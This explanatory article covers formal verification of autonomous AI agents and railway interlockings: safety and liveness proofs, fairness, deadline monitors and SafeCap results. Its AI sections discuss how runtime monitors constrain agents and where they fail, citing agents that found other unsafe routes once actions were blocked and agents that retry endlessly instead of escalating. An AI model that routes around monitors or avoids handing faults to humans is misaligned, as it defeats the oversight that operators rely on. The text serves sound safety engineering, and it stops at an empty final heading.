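# Formal verification that autonomous AI agents reach a safe state or hand over to a human

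## What it means to prove that a system always reaches a safe state

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers specified. Engineers apply it to microprocessors, communication protocols and railway signalling. Researchers have recently applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model selects actions, such as changing a file or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. Such an agent will eventually meet something it cannot handle, such as a failed service or an approval that never comes. Its designers may then want it to enter a protective state, in which it has stopped, refused or lost its permission to act, so that a particular hazard cannot occur. Or they may want it to escalate, which means handing the decision or the fault to a human. Escalation takes three separate events: the agent sends an alert, the channel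 delivers it, and the human acknowledges it. Either of the first two can happen without the next.

A proof covers every case within a mathematical model of the agent, whereas tests cover only the cases that were tried. The proof applies only to the faults listed in its fault model, which also sets any limits on how many may occur, when and in what combination. It doesn't cover a fault missing from that list, however common the fault is in practice. So "the agent always reaches a safe state" means little until the reader knows which states count as safe, what "reaches" means and which faults may occur along the way.

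### States, runs and a payment agent

The models consist of states and transitions. A state is a snapshot of everything the model represents, and a transition is a possible step from one state to another. A run is a sequence of states linked by transitions. Runs are infinite by convention, so if a system halts, its last state repeats forever.

Take an agent that pays a company's invoices. It has five named states:

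| From | Step | To |
|---|---|---|
| working | an invoice exceeds the agent's limit | awaiting approval |
| awaiting approval | a manager approves or rejects the payment | working |
| working | the bank refuses a payment and the agent tries again | working |
| working | the agent sends an alert to a person | escalated |
| escalated | the person's confirmation arrives | acknowledged |
| acknowledged | the person clears the fault, or shuts the agent down | working, or stopped |

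Only "stopped" is a protective state, because there the agent has lost its bank credentials, while in "escalated" it still holds them. The fault model initially contains one fault, in which the bank refuses a payment for a reason that retrying cannot fix, such as a closed account. The agent receives only an error code, so it cannot tell that retrying won't work. The fault can occur at any time and any number of times, and while it is outstanding the agent can only retry or send the alert.

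### Model checking and state explosion

A model checker is a program that examines all reachable states of such a model. It starts from the initial state, adds every state one step away, then every state one step from those, and continues until it finds no new states. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a specific run that violates the property. In their Turing lecture *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis date the method to 1981 papers by Clarke and Emerson in the United States and, independently, by Sifakis in France.

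*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) models the part of an agent that governs its actions, budget and obligations. The model has 273 reachable states, and five properties hold in all of them, including that no tool call can happen without a permission token. The checker was also given five deliberately broken versions of the model, and it catches each with the shortest possible counterexample. This is a sensible precaution, because a checker that has never rejected anything may be checking the wrong thing.

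The number of states soon grows far beyond small figures like 273 as a model gains detail. Adding a flag for an outstanding fault and a counter from 0 to 3 to the payment agent's five states gives at most 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 combinations. Ten such agents together have up to 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶. In *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Clarke calls this state explosion the method's major disadvantage and says it is unavoidable in the worst case, although better data structures and search algorithms can now handle extremely large numbers of states. Most modellers also simplify, for example by allowing two agents instead of ten or at most three messages in a queue, and the result then holds within those bounds.

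### Petri nets

For systems whose parts run side by side, a Petri net is often the more natural model. Carl Adam Petri introduced the idea in his 1962 dissertation. A net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. (These tokens are unrelated to a language model's tokens.) *Petri Nets* (Murata, 1989) reduces the net's behavior to one rule. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds enough tokens, normally one, and firing removes those tokens and puts new ones into the output places. The state of the net, called its marking, is the number of tokens in each place.

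Three places are enough for an example: "alerts waiting", "reviewer free" and "alert under review". The transition "take up" removes a token from each of the first two and puts one into the third. The transition "close" removes the token from "alert under review" and puts one back into "reviewer free". We can model check this net by hand by listing its markings. With two alerts waiting and one free reviewer, it starts at (2, 1, 0) and can only go through (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 0), where no transition can fire.

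A shorter method is to check that each transition leaves the sum of "reviewer free" and "under review" unchanged. The sum starts at 1, so the reviewer never handles two alerts at once, however many are waiting. Where this method applies, it avoids state explosion. But it doesn't show that alerts are answered in time. Nothing in this net limits how long an alert waits, which matters once there are more alerts than people to answer them.

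The words "safe" and "live" mean different things in Petri-net theory and in the rest of computer science. Murata calls a net "safe" if no place ever holds more than one token, and "live" if, from every reachable marking, every transition can still be fired by some further sequence. The reviewer's net is neither, but this is not a flaw. Lamport, who gave the words their wider meaning, admits in a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that he stole them from Petri nets, and adds that liveness of a Petri net is not a liveness property in his sense.

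### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided what one has to prove about a program into two kinds of claim. A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. For the payment agent, "no payment above the limit goes out without approval" is a safety property and "every fault leads to escalation" is a liveness property. Temporal logic, the usual notation for such claims, writes G for "always" and F for "eventually":

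- `G (large payment → approved)`
- `G (fault → F escalated)`

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a property P as a set of infinite runs. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ, and β for any continuation. P is a liveness property if every finite run α still has some continuation that lands in P:

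for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

An unapproved payment violates a safety property, and no later step can undo the violation. A liveness property, such as the requirement that an agent eventually send an alert, can still be met after a thousand retries because the alert may go out on the next step. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent pays nothing until approval comes, and approval does come" combines the safety property that the agent never pays before approval with the liveness property that approval eventually comes.

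Safety and liveness need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Lamport's example is a buffer with room for b messages, which one process fills and another empties. The proof shows that the number of messages starts between 0 and b and that no step takes it outside that range. This method doesn't list the runs, so it also works for models with infinitely many states, which is why theorem provers rely on it. A liveness proof uses a quantity that decreases with every step and cannot decrease forever.

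A design can satisfy one half and still be useless without the other. If the manager never answers, the payment agent stays in "awaiting approval" indefinitely, which protects the company's money but leaves its suppliers unpaid. *LoopSkill* (2026) reports a real case in which coding agents ran under a strict control protocol that required the model to produce exact identifiers, paths and report formats at each stage. Each check was sensible on its own, but no task reached finalization within the 1,800-second limit. The paper reasonably concludes that the protocol was not usable in that setting.

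### Can reach, will reach, will reach in time

"The agent reaches a safe state" can mean three things of very different strength. The branching form of temporal logic, CTL, separates them by adding A for "on all paths" and E for "on some path":

- `AG (fault → EF escalated)`: after any fault the agent *can* escalate, since some continuation leads there.
- `AG (fault → AF escalated)`: it *will* escalate, since every continuation leads there.
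- `AG (fault → AF≤T escalated)`: it will escalate *in time*, since every continuation leads there within T. (The bound is an addition to plain CTL.)

The payment agent currently satisfies only the "can" claim, because after each refusal it may either send the alert or retry, and it could keep retrying forever. A model checker would refute the "will" claim with a short path from the fault into a loop of retries and refusals. No finite run can refute a liveness property, but this loop does because it is a finite description of an infinite run in which the agent never sends the alert.

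In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) argues that showing a system can reach a state provides very little assurance, because knowing that something might happen is of almost no practical use without its probability. He does recommend such claims for checking the model itself. A program that never takes a step satisfies most safety properties, so if a model passes every test, it is worth checking that it can reach "escalated" at all.

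Checking for deadlocks, states in which no agent can act, is a common but weaker test that would also miss the endless retry, because the retrying agent can always try again. *TraceFix* (2026), which verifies the protocols by which several agents coordinate, checks for deadlocks but not liveness. It leaves liveness out because valid protocols contain unbounded loops (a reviewer may reject a draft indefinitely), so requiring termination would reject correct designs. That is a fair objection to requiring termination, but it doesn't apply to requiring that every fault leads to escalation, which permits endless work as long as no fault goes unreported.

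A counter fixes this. Let n start at 0, let each retry add 1, and permit a retry only while n is below 3. Each retry lowers 3 − n, which cannot fall below 0, so after the third failed retry the alert is the only step left. (If a crash and restart sets n back to 0, and the fault model allows unlimited crashes, the loop returns.) *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) builds a similar series of escalating steps into an agent's scheduler. A failed task goes through a retry, then a local patch, then a new plan, and the software refuses to patch any task that has not yet had its retry. That refusal is a safety property because it prevents skipped steps, while the retry limit forces the agent to move to the next step. However, the last step is a new plan, and none of the three steps involves a human.

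Even with the counter, the proof is incomplete, because nothing so far guarantees that the agent takes its one remaining step. The proof also needs a fairness assumption. Weak fairness means that a step that stays possible without interruption eventually happens. Strong fairness is a stronger assumption, under which a step that keeps becoming possible eventually happens, even if it is impossible in between. Weak fairness is enough for the agent with the counter, and an operating system that gives every process a turn largely provides it.

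Assuming strong fairness would also make the property provable for the original agent, without changing the agent. The agent cannot send the alert while it waits for the bank's reply, so the alert is possible repeatedly but not continuously. Strong fairness covers this case and would rule out the endless retry. But nothing in the software guarantees strong fairness, because a language model that receives the same error may well produce the same retry every time.

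Lamport gives a test for whether a fairness assumption is too strong. The assumption may exclude infinite runs, but every finite run the program permits must still have a continuation that satisfies it. For example, suppose two processes each raise a flag and then wait for the other's flag to come down. If both raise their flags before either checks the other's, they wait forever. An overly strong fairness condition would let someone "prove" that this deadlock never happens, because the condition forbids the step that leads to it.

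Simplified models can also leave liveness properties untested. In *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), eleven safety properties held throughout a bounded model with two agents. But the bounds on shared resources cut off the runs in which the liveness properties would have applied, so finding no liveness violations was not evidence that those properties hold.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses CTL to check an agent's plan before any of it runs. It translates the plan into a finite model, passes this to a model checker, and describes any counterexample in plain words to the language model, which can then repair the plan. The finite model represents a loop as a free choice between repeating and exiting, so the property "the plan always finishes" fails for any plan with a loop unless the modeller adds a fairness assumption that loops end.

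One of their policies for a security team requires that a ticket "must be resolved or escalated" before the agent finishes. Their formula requires that an open ticket is eventually closed. Unless "closed" covers both outcomes, the formula omits escalation. Such errors are common when language models translate requirements into formal languages. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a formal planning language kept their meaning.

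### Deadlines, and monitors that can only halt

A proof that a system "eventually" reaches a safe state sets no time limit, so it would still hold if the system took a billion years. Lamport concedes that this makes liveness, the "eventually" kind of property, useless in theory. He defends it in practice because it is easier to prove than a time limit, and because a system that never responds certainly won't respond soon enough.

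Adding a deadline turns the claim into a safety property, by Alpern and Schneider's definition. If the agent must escalate within 60 seconds, a run that reaches the 61st second without an alert has violated the property, and nothing later in the run can undo that. One can therefore prove the property with an invariant, and a monitor can detect a violation while the system runs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives "a drift alarm fires within k steps" as a property that existing monitoring tools can check.

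The proof needs a model of time. In Lamport's treatment, a separate process advances a clock variable, and where a program must act by some deadline, the clock cannot pass that deadline until the program has acted. A real clock keeps running whether or not the program has acted, so this rule amounts to an assumption that the processor will run the right code soon enough.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor evaluates each run separately, without knowing what comes next. It cannot let an unacceptable run continue on the chance that later steps will make it acceptable, because the program might stop right there. It must also reject any unacceptable run after finitely many steps. Properties that meet these conditions are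 safety properties. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except serve that customer. A monitor can block every other action but cannot make the seller serve, so a seller who simply stops has broken no rule the monitor can enforce.

Not every safety property is enforceable either. "Nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time still passes and the customer is still waiting. Basin, Jugé and colleagues generalise this point in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor for the payment agent can prevent a bank transfer, but it can only observe a tick of the clock or a refusal by the bank.

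A monitor can thus enforce "no large payment without approval" by halting the payment agent, but halting the agent cannot make it send an alert. A survey by Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. In one study of agents that handle transactions, even with 94 per cent of unsafe actions blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey rates the evidence for most of its main findings as very weak.

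### When the channel may lose every message

So far we have assumed that the alert always arrives. Suppose the fault model now allows the channel between agent and human to lose any number of messages. Then there is a possible run in which the channel loses every message, so the agent never receives an acknowledgement from the human. This run exists under every protocol, because a protocol determines only who sends what and when. No protocol can therefore guarantee that the agent reaches "acknowledged". Resending doesn't help, because in this run the channel loses every copy too.

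With a milder fault model the guarantee comes back by degrees. Say that a message which arrives takes at most d seconds, that the human answers each alert within h seconds, and that the agent resends every r seconds until it has an answer:

| What the channel may do | Strongest guarantee about acknowledgement |
|---|---|
| lose nothing | within 2d + h |
| lose at most k messages in all | within kr + 2d + h |
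| lose any number, but not every copy for ever | eventually, with no time limit |
| lose everything | none; acknowledgement is merely possible |

The second row follows because each loss spoils at most one attempt, so one of the first k + 1 attempts must succeed. The third row depends on strong fairness, this time of the channel.

In every row, the agent can guarantee a property that does not depend on the channel: *acknowledged or stopped within T*. A local timer starts when the bank first refuses and keeps running through the retries. An acknowledgement cancels the timer. Otherwise the timer fires and withdraws the agent's credentials. This also avoids Schneider's difficulty with time, since halting is now one of the two outcomes the property allows. If the human received the alert but the reply was lost, the agent stops unnecessarily, which causes some delay but loses no money.

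The guarantee has traded an assumption about the network for several about the machine:

- The clock works, and goes on working when the agent hangs. If T is 60 seconds, a stop needs up to 5 seconds to take effect and the clock may run 1 per cent slow, the timer must fire at a reading of 54.
- The stop is effective. A transfer already on its way to the bank is beyond recall, and a second copy of the agent with its own credentials carries on.
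- Every payment passes through the component that the timer controls. This condition is known as complete mediation, and Schneider lists it among the premises of any monitor.
- The agent cannot reset the timer or alter the monitor.
- The agent notices the fault. A payment that the bank silently drops starts no timer.

### Failing towards refusal

The first of these assumptions can be wrong, because a timer can fail like any other part. In the design above, a failed timer sends no stop command, so the agent keeps its credentials. Under the fail-safe principle, which railway signalling has long followed, a credible failure of the protection must not silently leave permission in place. For the payment agent, this means replacing credentials that last until they are revoked with ones that expire every few seconds unless the monitor renews them. If the monitor crashes or loses its connection to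 the bank, the credentials expire and the system enters the protective state. This design still depends on the bank's clock working and on the monitor not renewing credentials when it should let them expire.

Large machines separate protection from control for similar reasons. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) describes the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. ATLAS has a dedicated, redundant safety system that can override normal operation and bring equipment into a safe state without the routine controls. Sakharov also insists that safety constrains the transitions between states as well as the states themselves. For example, stopping the payment agent between the two halves of a transfer may leave the accounts in a worse state than letting it finish.

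The principle is hard to apply because someone has to judge which failures are credible. On 19 September 2008, during tests at the same accelerator, an electrical fault grew into an arc that wrecked equipment and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The designers had analysed helium releases beforehand and set a maximum credible incident, but Sakharov reports that the actual flow was substantially greater.

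## Railway interlockings: proving that no signal clears into danger

On a railway, the usual protective state is a red signal. A train at speed needs a long distance to stop and cannot steer around an obstacle, so its driver depends on signals for permission to enter the track ahead. A system called the interlocking grants this permission. It lets a signal clear (change from red to green) only after it has set and locked the route beyond the signal and found it free of trains. Researchers have applied formal verification to working interlockings since at least 1995, according to *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs* by James, Moller and Roggenbach. Commercial signalling projects now use some of the resulting tools.

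### How an interlocking sets a route

Points are the movable rails at a junction, which send a train left or right. A track circuit is an electrical circuit that detects a train on one section of track. A route runs from one signal to the next and needs certain points in certain positions. Busard, Cappart and colleagues (2015), in *Verification of railway interlocking systems*, describe what happens at Namêche, a small Belgian station with 14 routes, when a signaller requests the route from signal KM to track 045:

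1. The interlocking checks that no other route has reserved the points and track sections that this one needs.
2. It commands four sets of points to the right positions.
3. It compares the position that each set reports with the one it commanded.
4. If these agree and every track circuit on the route reads clear, it turns signal KM green.

Once the train passes the signal, the interlocking turns the signal back to red and releases each section of the route after the train has left it. A missing condition can cause a collision or derailment. If the first check overlooks a section, two trains may get green signals onto the same track. If the interlocking releases points too early, the points may move under a train.

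Many equipment faults result in a red signal without any special handling. If points jam halfway, the interlocking never detects them in the right position, so the signal never clears. A conventional track circuit reads clear only while current flows through the rails to a relay, so a broken wire has the same effect as a train. But a red signal does not protect a train that has already passed it or is too close to stop, so the interlocking must also keep the points ahead of such a train locked.

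### From control data to transitions

Interlocking software usually consists of a general program used at every site and data that describe one site. British Rail and two suppliers developed a widely used design, Solid State Interlocking (SSI), in the 1980s. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, call it the predominant computer-based interlocking on Britain's main lines and point out that its site data are really a program.

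At Namêche, which also uses the SSI language, the entry for the route from signal CM to track 044 checks that the route is not already active, that six sets of points are free to move as required, and that three locks are open. If so, it activates the route, commands the points and closes the locks. Engineers write such entries by hand. Busard and colleagues say that reviews and simulator tests easily find a missing condition in one entry, but errors involving several simultaneous requests are much harder to find because there are too many combinations to try.

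An SSI runs its data in an endless loop, reading the state of the equipment, working out the responses and sending out commands. The model's variables record facts such as whether a train occupies a section, and each transition is one update that the data permit.

Other interlockings run ladder logic, a graphical language for industrial controllers. Each rung computes the new value of one variable from the inputs, the new values on the rungs above and the values from the previous cycle. The program can be written as one logical formula, T, that relates each state to the next.

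A British SSI program has some 1,500 to 2,500 yes-or-no variables, which gives around 2²⁰⁰⁰ conceivable states, far too many to list.

### Proving a rule one step at a time

An invariant avoids the listing, but someone must first choose it. Iliasov and colleagues use signalling principles, the detailed rules by which railways keep the risk of collision acceptable. One such rule is that whenever the interlocking commands points to a new position, every track section over those points is clear. They consider the more obvious invariant, "trains never collide", almost hopeless to prove in the strict sense, because drivers occasionally misjudge their braking and pass red signals, and because railways deliberately let trains share a platform or couple together.

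As with Lamport's buffer, proving a rule P takes two checks. Here I describes the starting states and P′ is the same rule applied to the next state:

- `I → P`: the rule holds when the system starts.
- `P ∧ T → P′`: if the rule holds before a transition, it holds afterwards.

A rule is an inductive invariant if it holds in the initial state and every transition preserves it. It then holds in every reachable state, however long the system runs. SafeCap, the tool that Iliasov and colleagues built for SSI, checks about 50 rules against typically 10,000 transitions, so it must prove about 500,000 small theorems. Each additional transition adds about 50 theorems, whereas each additional Boolean variable would double the number of possible states.

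### False alarms from states that never occur

The check on transitions starts from every state in which P holds, including states that the interlocking can never enter. It can therefore reject a correct program. James and colleagues illustrate this with a toy program that has three variables and one input, a. At the start x and y are both true, and each cycle computes:

`x′ = ¬x ∧ y`  `y′ = y`  `z′ = a ⊕ y′`

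The symbol ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true. The rule to prove is that at least one of x and y is true. This always holds because y starts true and never changes. But the checker also checks the state in which x is true and y is false. The rule holds in that state, but one cycle later both are false, so the checker reports a violation that no run of the program can produce.

The remedy is to add an invariant that excludes the spurious state, here "x is never true while y is false". The check becomes `P ∧ Inv ∧ T → P′`, and it succeeds. The added invariant also needs a proof, because a false one could hide a real violation.

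In practice, the hard part is finding these extra invariants. James and colleagues developed a ladder-logic verifier with the manufacturer Siemens Mobility between 2007 and 2022. They ran it on about ten interlockings with up to 12,000 rungs, checking some 350 principles in about two hours per interlocking, and found mistakes that Siemens considers impossible to detect by testing. However, around 35 to 40 per cent of the properties remained undecided, because the inductive check failed but a search forward from the starting states found no real violation within a reasonable number of cycles. Researchers on a later project at Swansea University tried IC3, an algorithm that constructs the missing invariants itself by ruling out groups of states that lead to a violation, one group at a time. It decided all the properties, each in under a second.

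Some alarms result from real program behavior that doesn't matter on the track. For example, an output may flip for a single cycle, which is too brief to observe on the railway. The Siemens tool can ignore such flips, but James and colleagues advise engineers to turn this option on only after studying the original counterexample.

### Signal 21: from a failed proof to the fault

When a proof fails because there is a real fault, someone has to find that fault using a counterexample that may contain thousands or even millions of variables. Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, proposes a way to explain such failures and demonstrates it on a small layout. Signal 21 stands before a set of points, also numbered 21. The route runs over track 1 to signal 31 if the points lie to the right, and over track 2 to signal 33 if they lie to the left.

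The rule is that a signal may show green only if a safe route starts there. A route is safe when all of these hold:

- The interlocking has locked it for a train movement.
- Its points are in the correct positions.
- No train occupies any part of it.
- No other locked route overlaps it.

Here is the logic that controls the signal:

```
green21 = lock21 ∧ ¬lock32 ∧ ¬lock34 ∧ tc21 ∧
          ( left21  ∧ tc2 ∧ (¬lock22 ∨ left22)
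          ∨ right21 ∧ tc1 ∧ (¬lock22 ∨ right22) )
```

The variable `lock21` is true when the interlocking has locked a route from signal 21, and `tc1` is true when track 1 is free. The terms with `lock22`, `lock32` and `lock34` exclude overlapping routes from other signals. The rule is provable from this logic and the physical fact that points cannot lie left and right at once.

Eriksson then deletes `tc1` from the last line. The solver now finds a state in which the points lie to the right and signal 21 is green while a train stands on track 1. To explain the failure, the method works backwards through the definitions. At each level it keeps the parts of the formula that decide whether the whole is true, and where several qualify it generally ranks them by how directly they refer to the interlocking's inputs. This produces three chains:

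| Starting fact | Traced back to | What an engineer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Signal 21 shows green | `green21` is true | Expected, because the signal is lit |
| The route to signal 31 is unsafe | It is not free of trains; track 1 is occupied; `tc1` is false | The logic for signal 21 doesn't contain `tc1`, which is the fault |
| The route to signal 33 is unsafe | The points are not to the left; `left21` is false | Expected, and the logic does check `left21` |

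The method cannot identify the middle chain by itself, because that requires knowing what the interlocking is for. Still, comparing three short chains with the control logic is far easier than reading a full list of variables. The demonstration used a single planted fault on a layout with eight routes, so it is weak evidence of how readable the chains would be for a large station.

### SafeCap on British interlockings

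SafeCap takes the plan and SSI data that signalling engineers already use and reports violations in the same notation, so they don't need to learn any logic. Over two years Iliasov and colleagues used it on 26 British interlockings, six as trials and 20 in live signalling projects. They give figures for three recent projects, each checked against 55 rules on a 16-core PC:

| Project | Routes | Transitions | Time | Peak memory |
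|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 64 | 4,462 | 3 seconds | 4 GB |
| X | 140 | 11,078 | 37 seconds | 42 GB |
| Z | 190 | 112,560 | 265 seconds | 67 GB |

Z has about a third more routes than X but ten times as many transitions. The difficulty depends more on how intricate the site's code is than on the size of the layout. The human work also takes much longer than the automated proof. SYSTRA's *SafeCap*, an account from the engineering firm that co-developed the tool, reports that the whole process takes a couple of days per data set, including configuration and a written commentary on the results.

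The reported violations fall into four groups, one of which is plain errors. In trials on data not in service, SafeCap found the errors the team had planted and others that nobody running the trials knew about. According to SYSTRA, some of the detected errors would have let points move under a train.

Other violations are vulnerabilities, where the data are safe now only because of how another part of the interlocking works. For example, several sections of a route may lock sets of points that always move together. To save processing power, the data may test only whether the last of these sections is free, since the interlocking always releases the earlier ones first. If someone later changed the release order, this test could become unsafe, and that person might never check the rules for moving the points.

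Some violations are intentional, such as a rule that lets one train couple to another. The rest are false alarms, where SafeCap fails to prove a provable theorem. This happens for fewer than 1 in 10,000 provable theorems, but project X involves about 609,000 theorems, so an engineer could still have up to 60 false alarms to examine.

In 2022 SafeCap was an advisory tool that supplemented manual checking and testing. Its developers were preparing a safety case, the documented argument that would allow it to replace some of that work. The main danger of replacing manual work is a false negative, in which the tool misreads the SSI code or omits a violation from its report and a serious error goes into service.

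Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2023) reported in *The SafeCap trajectory* that SafeCap had formal approval for use on the UK railway and that they had applied it to many commercial projects. In *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking*, Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky (2025) formalised SafeCap's inference rules in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This matters because a mistake in those rules could cause a false negative, in which SafeCap passes an unsafe interlocking. The formalisation doesn't show that the software implements the rules correctly.

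### Dividing a large station

Busard and colleagues modelled the interlocking at Namêche together with two simulated trains, so they could check directly that trains never collide or derail. They used the model checker NuSMV, which represents large sets of states as compact formulas. It checked 132 invariants in under 15 minutes, but seven further properties in the temporal logic CTL took about 100 hours. Each of the seven required a condition to hold in every reachable state, so the team wrote an algorithm that compares each condition with the set of reachable states instead of searching backwards through the model. This cut the time to 10 hours.

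The rules were written from the track layout rather than the control data, so that a mistake in the data could not carry over into them. They were then tested with planted errors. When a set of points was assigned the wrong lock, the checker found a run in which the points moved under a train. When a lock was missing on one section, it found a run that ended in a collision.

Braine-l'Alleud, another Belgian station, has 32 routes and was too large for this method. In *Verification of railway interlocking*, Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues (2016) report that NuSMV took six days to compute the reachable states with only 16 routes enabled. They therefore split the model in two at the platforms, with 16 routes on each side.

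The cut creates a new danger, since each half could send a train to the same platform from opposite ends. The station prevents this with two direction locks per platform, A and B, and the proof gives each half a contract:

- If the left half shows green towards platform 101, lock A is closed and lock B is open.
- If the right half shows green towards platform 101, lock B is closed and lock A is open.

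The two signals cannot be green at the same time, because lock A would have to be both closed and open. The tool only has to prove that each half satisfies its own contract and that the two contracts together imply the rule for the station. Proving this for four such contracts took under 28 seconds, compared with 1,242 seconds on the undivided model.

The model connects the halves directly, so information about each half's locks reaches the other instantly and without error. If separate interlockings controlled the halves, the proof would depend on the link between them being equally fast and reliable. James and colleagues encountered a similar problem at Siemens, where some principles hold only if the neighbouring interlocking behaves as expected. Their tool documents these assumptions and lets the engineer verify with or without them.

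### One proof for every station

A proof about one station's data has to be repeated for the next station and after each change. RFI, the company that manages Italy's railway network, is developing a generic logic that its engineers can configure for a whole class of stations, and researchers are trying to verify it once for all of them. Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi report problems with two earlier attempts in *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024). Checking the generated code for a particular station scaled poorly, and the result would have covered only that station. Treating the generic logic as a single set of formulas made the formulas too large and hard to reason about.

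The new approach uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what must be true before and after each operation, and Dafny tries to prove that these conditions hold for any number of objects. In the simplified example, a station has any number of tracks and routes. A route can become active only if all its tracks are free and point the right way, and activating the route locks those tracks.

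The property is that two routes sharing a track are never both active. It is true but not inductive, for the same reason as in the toy program. Suppose route A is active while the track it shares with route B is free. The property holds because only A is active, but B can then become active too and violate it. The system never reaches the state where A is active and the track is free, because activating A locks the track.

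Dafny therefore needs the extra invariant that no active route uses a free track. A parameterised model checker, which verifies a system for every possible number of components, found this invariant in less than a second, and Dafny could then complete the proof.

The result is encouraging but preliminary. The researchers wrote the Dafny code themselves and chose by hand the few variables the model checker needed. They expect that finding the right simplification will be the hardest part of verifying the full logic, and no algorithm can solve the general problem in every case.

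Even a complete generic proof would not show that each station's configuration is correct. The configuration lists the tracks that each route uses. If the list for one route omits a track, the theorem still holds for the listed tracks, but two trains could meet on the omitted one.

### What the railway software standard asks for

European railway software follows EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), which replaced EN 50128. *Railway Applications* (2024), from the Slovak standards office ÚNMS SR, schedules EN 50128 for withdrawal in Slovakia on 30 October 2026. The old standard already "highly recommended" formal methods for the most critical software. But *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (2021), by Ferrari, Mazzanti and colleagues, found that companies made rather limited use of them, mainly because most tools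 fitted poorly into existing development processes.

In the current standard, "highly recommended" means that a developer who leaves a technique out must document the reasons for using alternatives. The standard grades safety-related software from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding level, and treats formal methods differently at different stages:

- For modelling, it highly recommends formal methods at all four levels. A developer needs only one technique from a list that also includes state machines, Petri nets and data-flow diagrams.
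- For program components at SIL 3 and 4, it highly recommends formal proof. The approved combinations contain either proof or static analysis (examining code without running it), and both also require testing. Proof can thus replace static analysis, but not tests.
- For site data at SIL 3 and 4, it also highly recommends formal proof, but no approved combination includes it, and functional testing is mandatory.

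An assessor may accept other combinations if the developer can justify them. The developer would need to do this to replace an approved technique with a tool like SafeCap, which checks site data.

The standard advises against using artificial intelligence and machine learning in the software architecture at all four levels. *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice of a draft amendment from the Estonian standards body EVS, says the amendment will clarify these provisions without changing the requirements, for instance by explaining that they don't strictly apply to support tools.

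### An interlocking that never shows green

If signal 21 were permanently red, the proof would still succeed, because the rule restricts only green signals. Eriksson points this out and adds that such an interlocking would be unfit for its purpose. An interlocking that never activated a route or moved any points would also pass all the safety rules described above.

Engineers therefore check progress separately, mostly by testing. In Belgium, the expert who wrote the data runs functional tests to confirm that the system responds properly to the controller's commands. Busard and colleagues also used the reachable states of the Namêche model to extract a table of the routes that can be active at the same time, and they found 32 compatible sets of three routes and none larger. The table would be empty if the interlocking never activated a route, so it shows that routes can become active, but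 not that they always will.

Busard and colleagues did not verify any liveness properties. They leave "any train entering a route will eventually leave it" to future work, although their model already includes a relevant fairness assumption, that a train waiting at a green signal eventually moves. For Braine-l'Alleud, Limbrée and colleagues used k-liveness, an algorithm that can prove liveness. It shows that an event eventually stops happening by finding a number K that the event's count never exceeds, much as the retry counter did for the payment agent. However, the example formulas they print for it only restrict the next step. One requires a signal to return to red as soon as a train has entered the route, which is a safety property.

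A useful liveness property would also need a fault model. "Every requested route eventually gets a green signal" is false for a correct interlocking if the points jam, because the signal should then stay red. The property would have to assume that the points respond, the trains ahead move on and conflicting routes come free. When one of these assumptions fails, the signaller and driver have to resolve the situation under the railway's operating rules, which none of these proofs model.

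### What the proofs take for granted

The safety proofs have assumptions of their own, mostly about the equipment and documents around the software:

- **Train detection.** Eriksson's model defines "track 1 is occupied" to mean that `tc1` is false. A train that the track circuit misses therefore doesn't exist in the model.
- **Points detection.** The model allows points to be left, right or in between, but not to report "right" while lying to the left.
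- **Wiring.** Iliasov and colleagues require each input and output to connect to the equipment that the data name. Points that the plan shows moving together must also do so on the ground.
- **Plans and data.** The equipment must match the signalling plan. Busard and colleagues can detect a disagreement between their track layout and the control data, but not an error that both contain.
- **Hardware.** SafeCap verifies how the interlocking computes its responses. It relies on separate safety cases for reading the inputs and sending the commands.
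- **Drivers.** The simulated trains at Namêche always obey signals. Real railways allow for mistakes by keeping a stretch of track clear beyond many red signals, and SafeCap's rules can cover that provision but not the driver's braking.

If the track circuit on track 1 reads clear while a train stands there, `tc1` is true and the correct logic for signal 21 can turn the signal green, sending a second train towards the first. The proof remains valid, but it assumes that the track circuit reads correctly, and railways have had accidents in which such an assumption failed.

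## A level crossing modelled as a Petri net with faults

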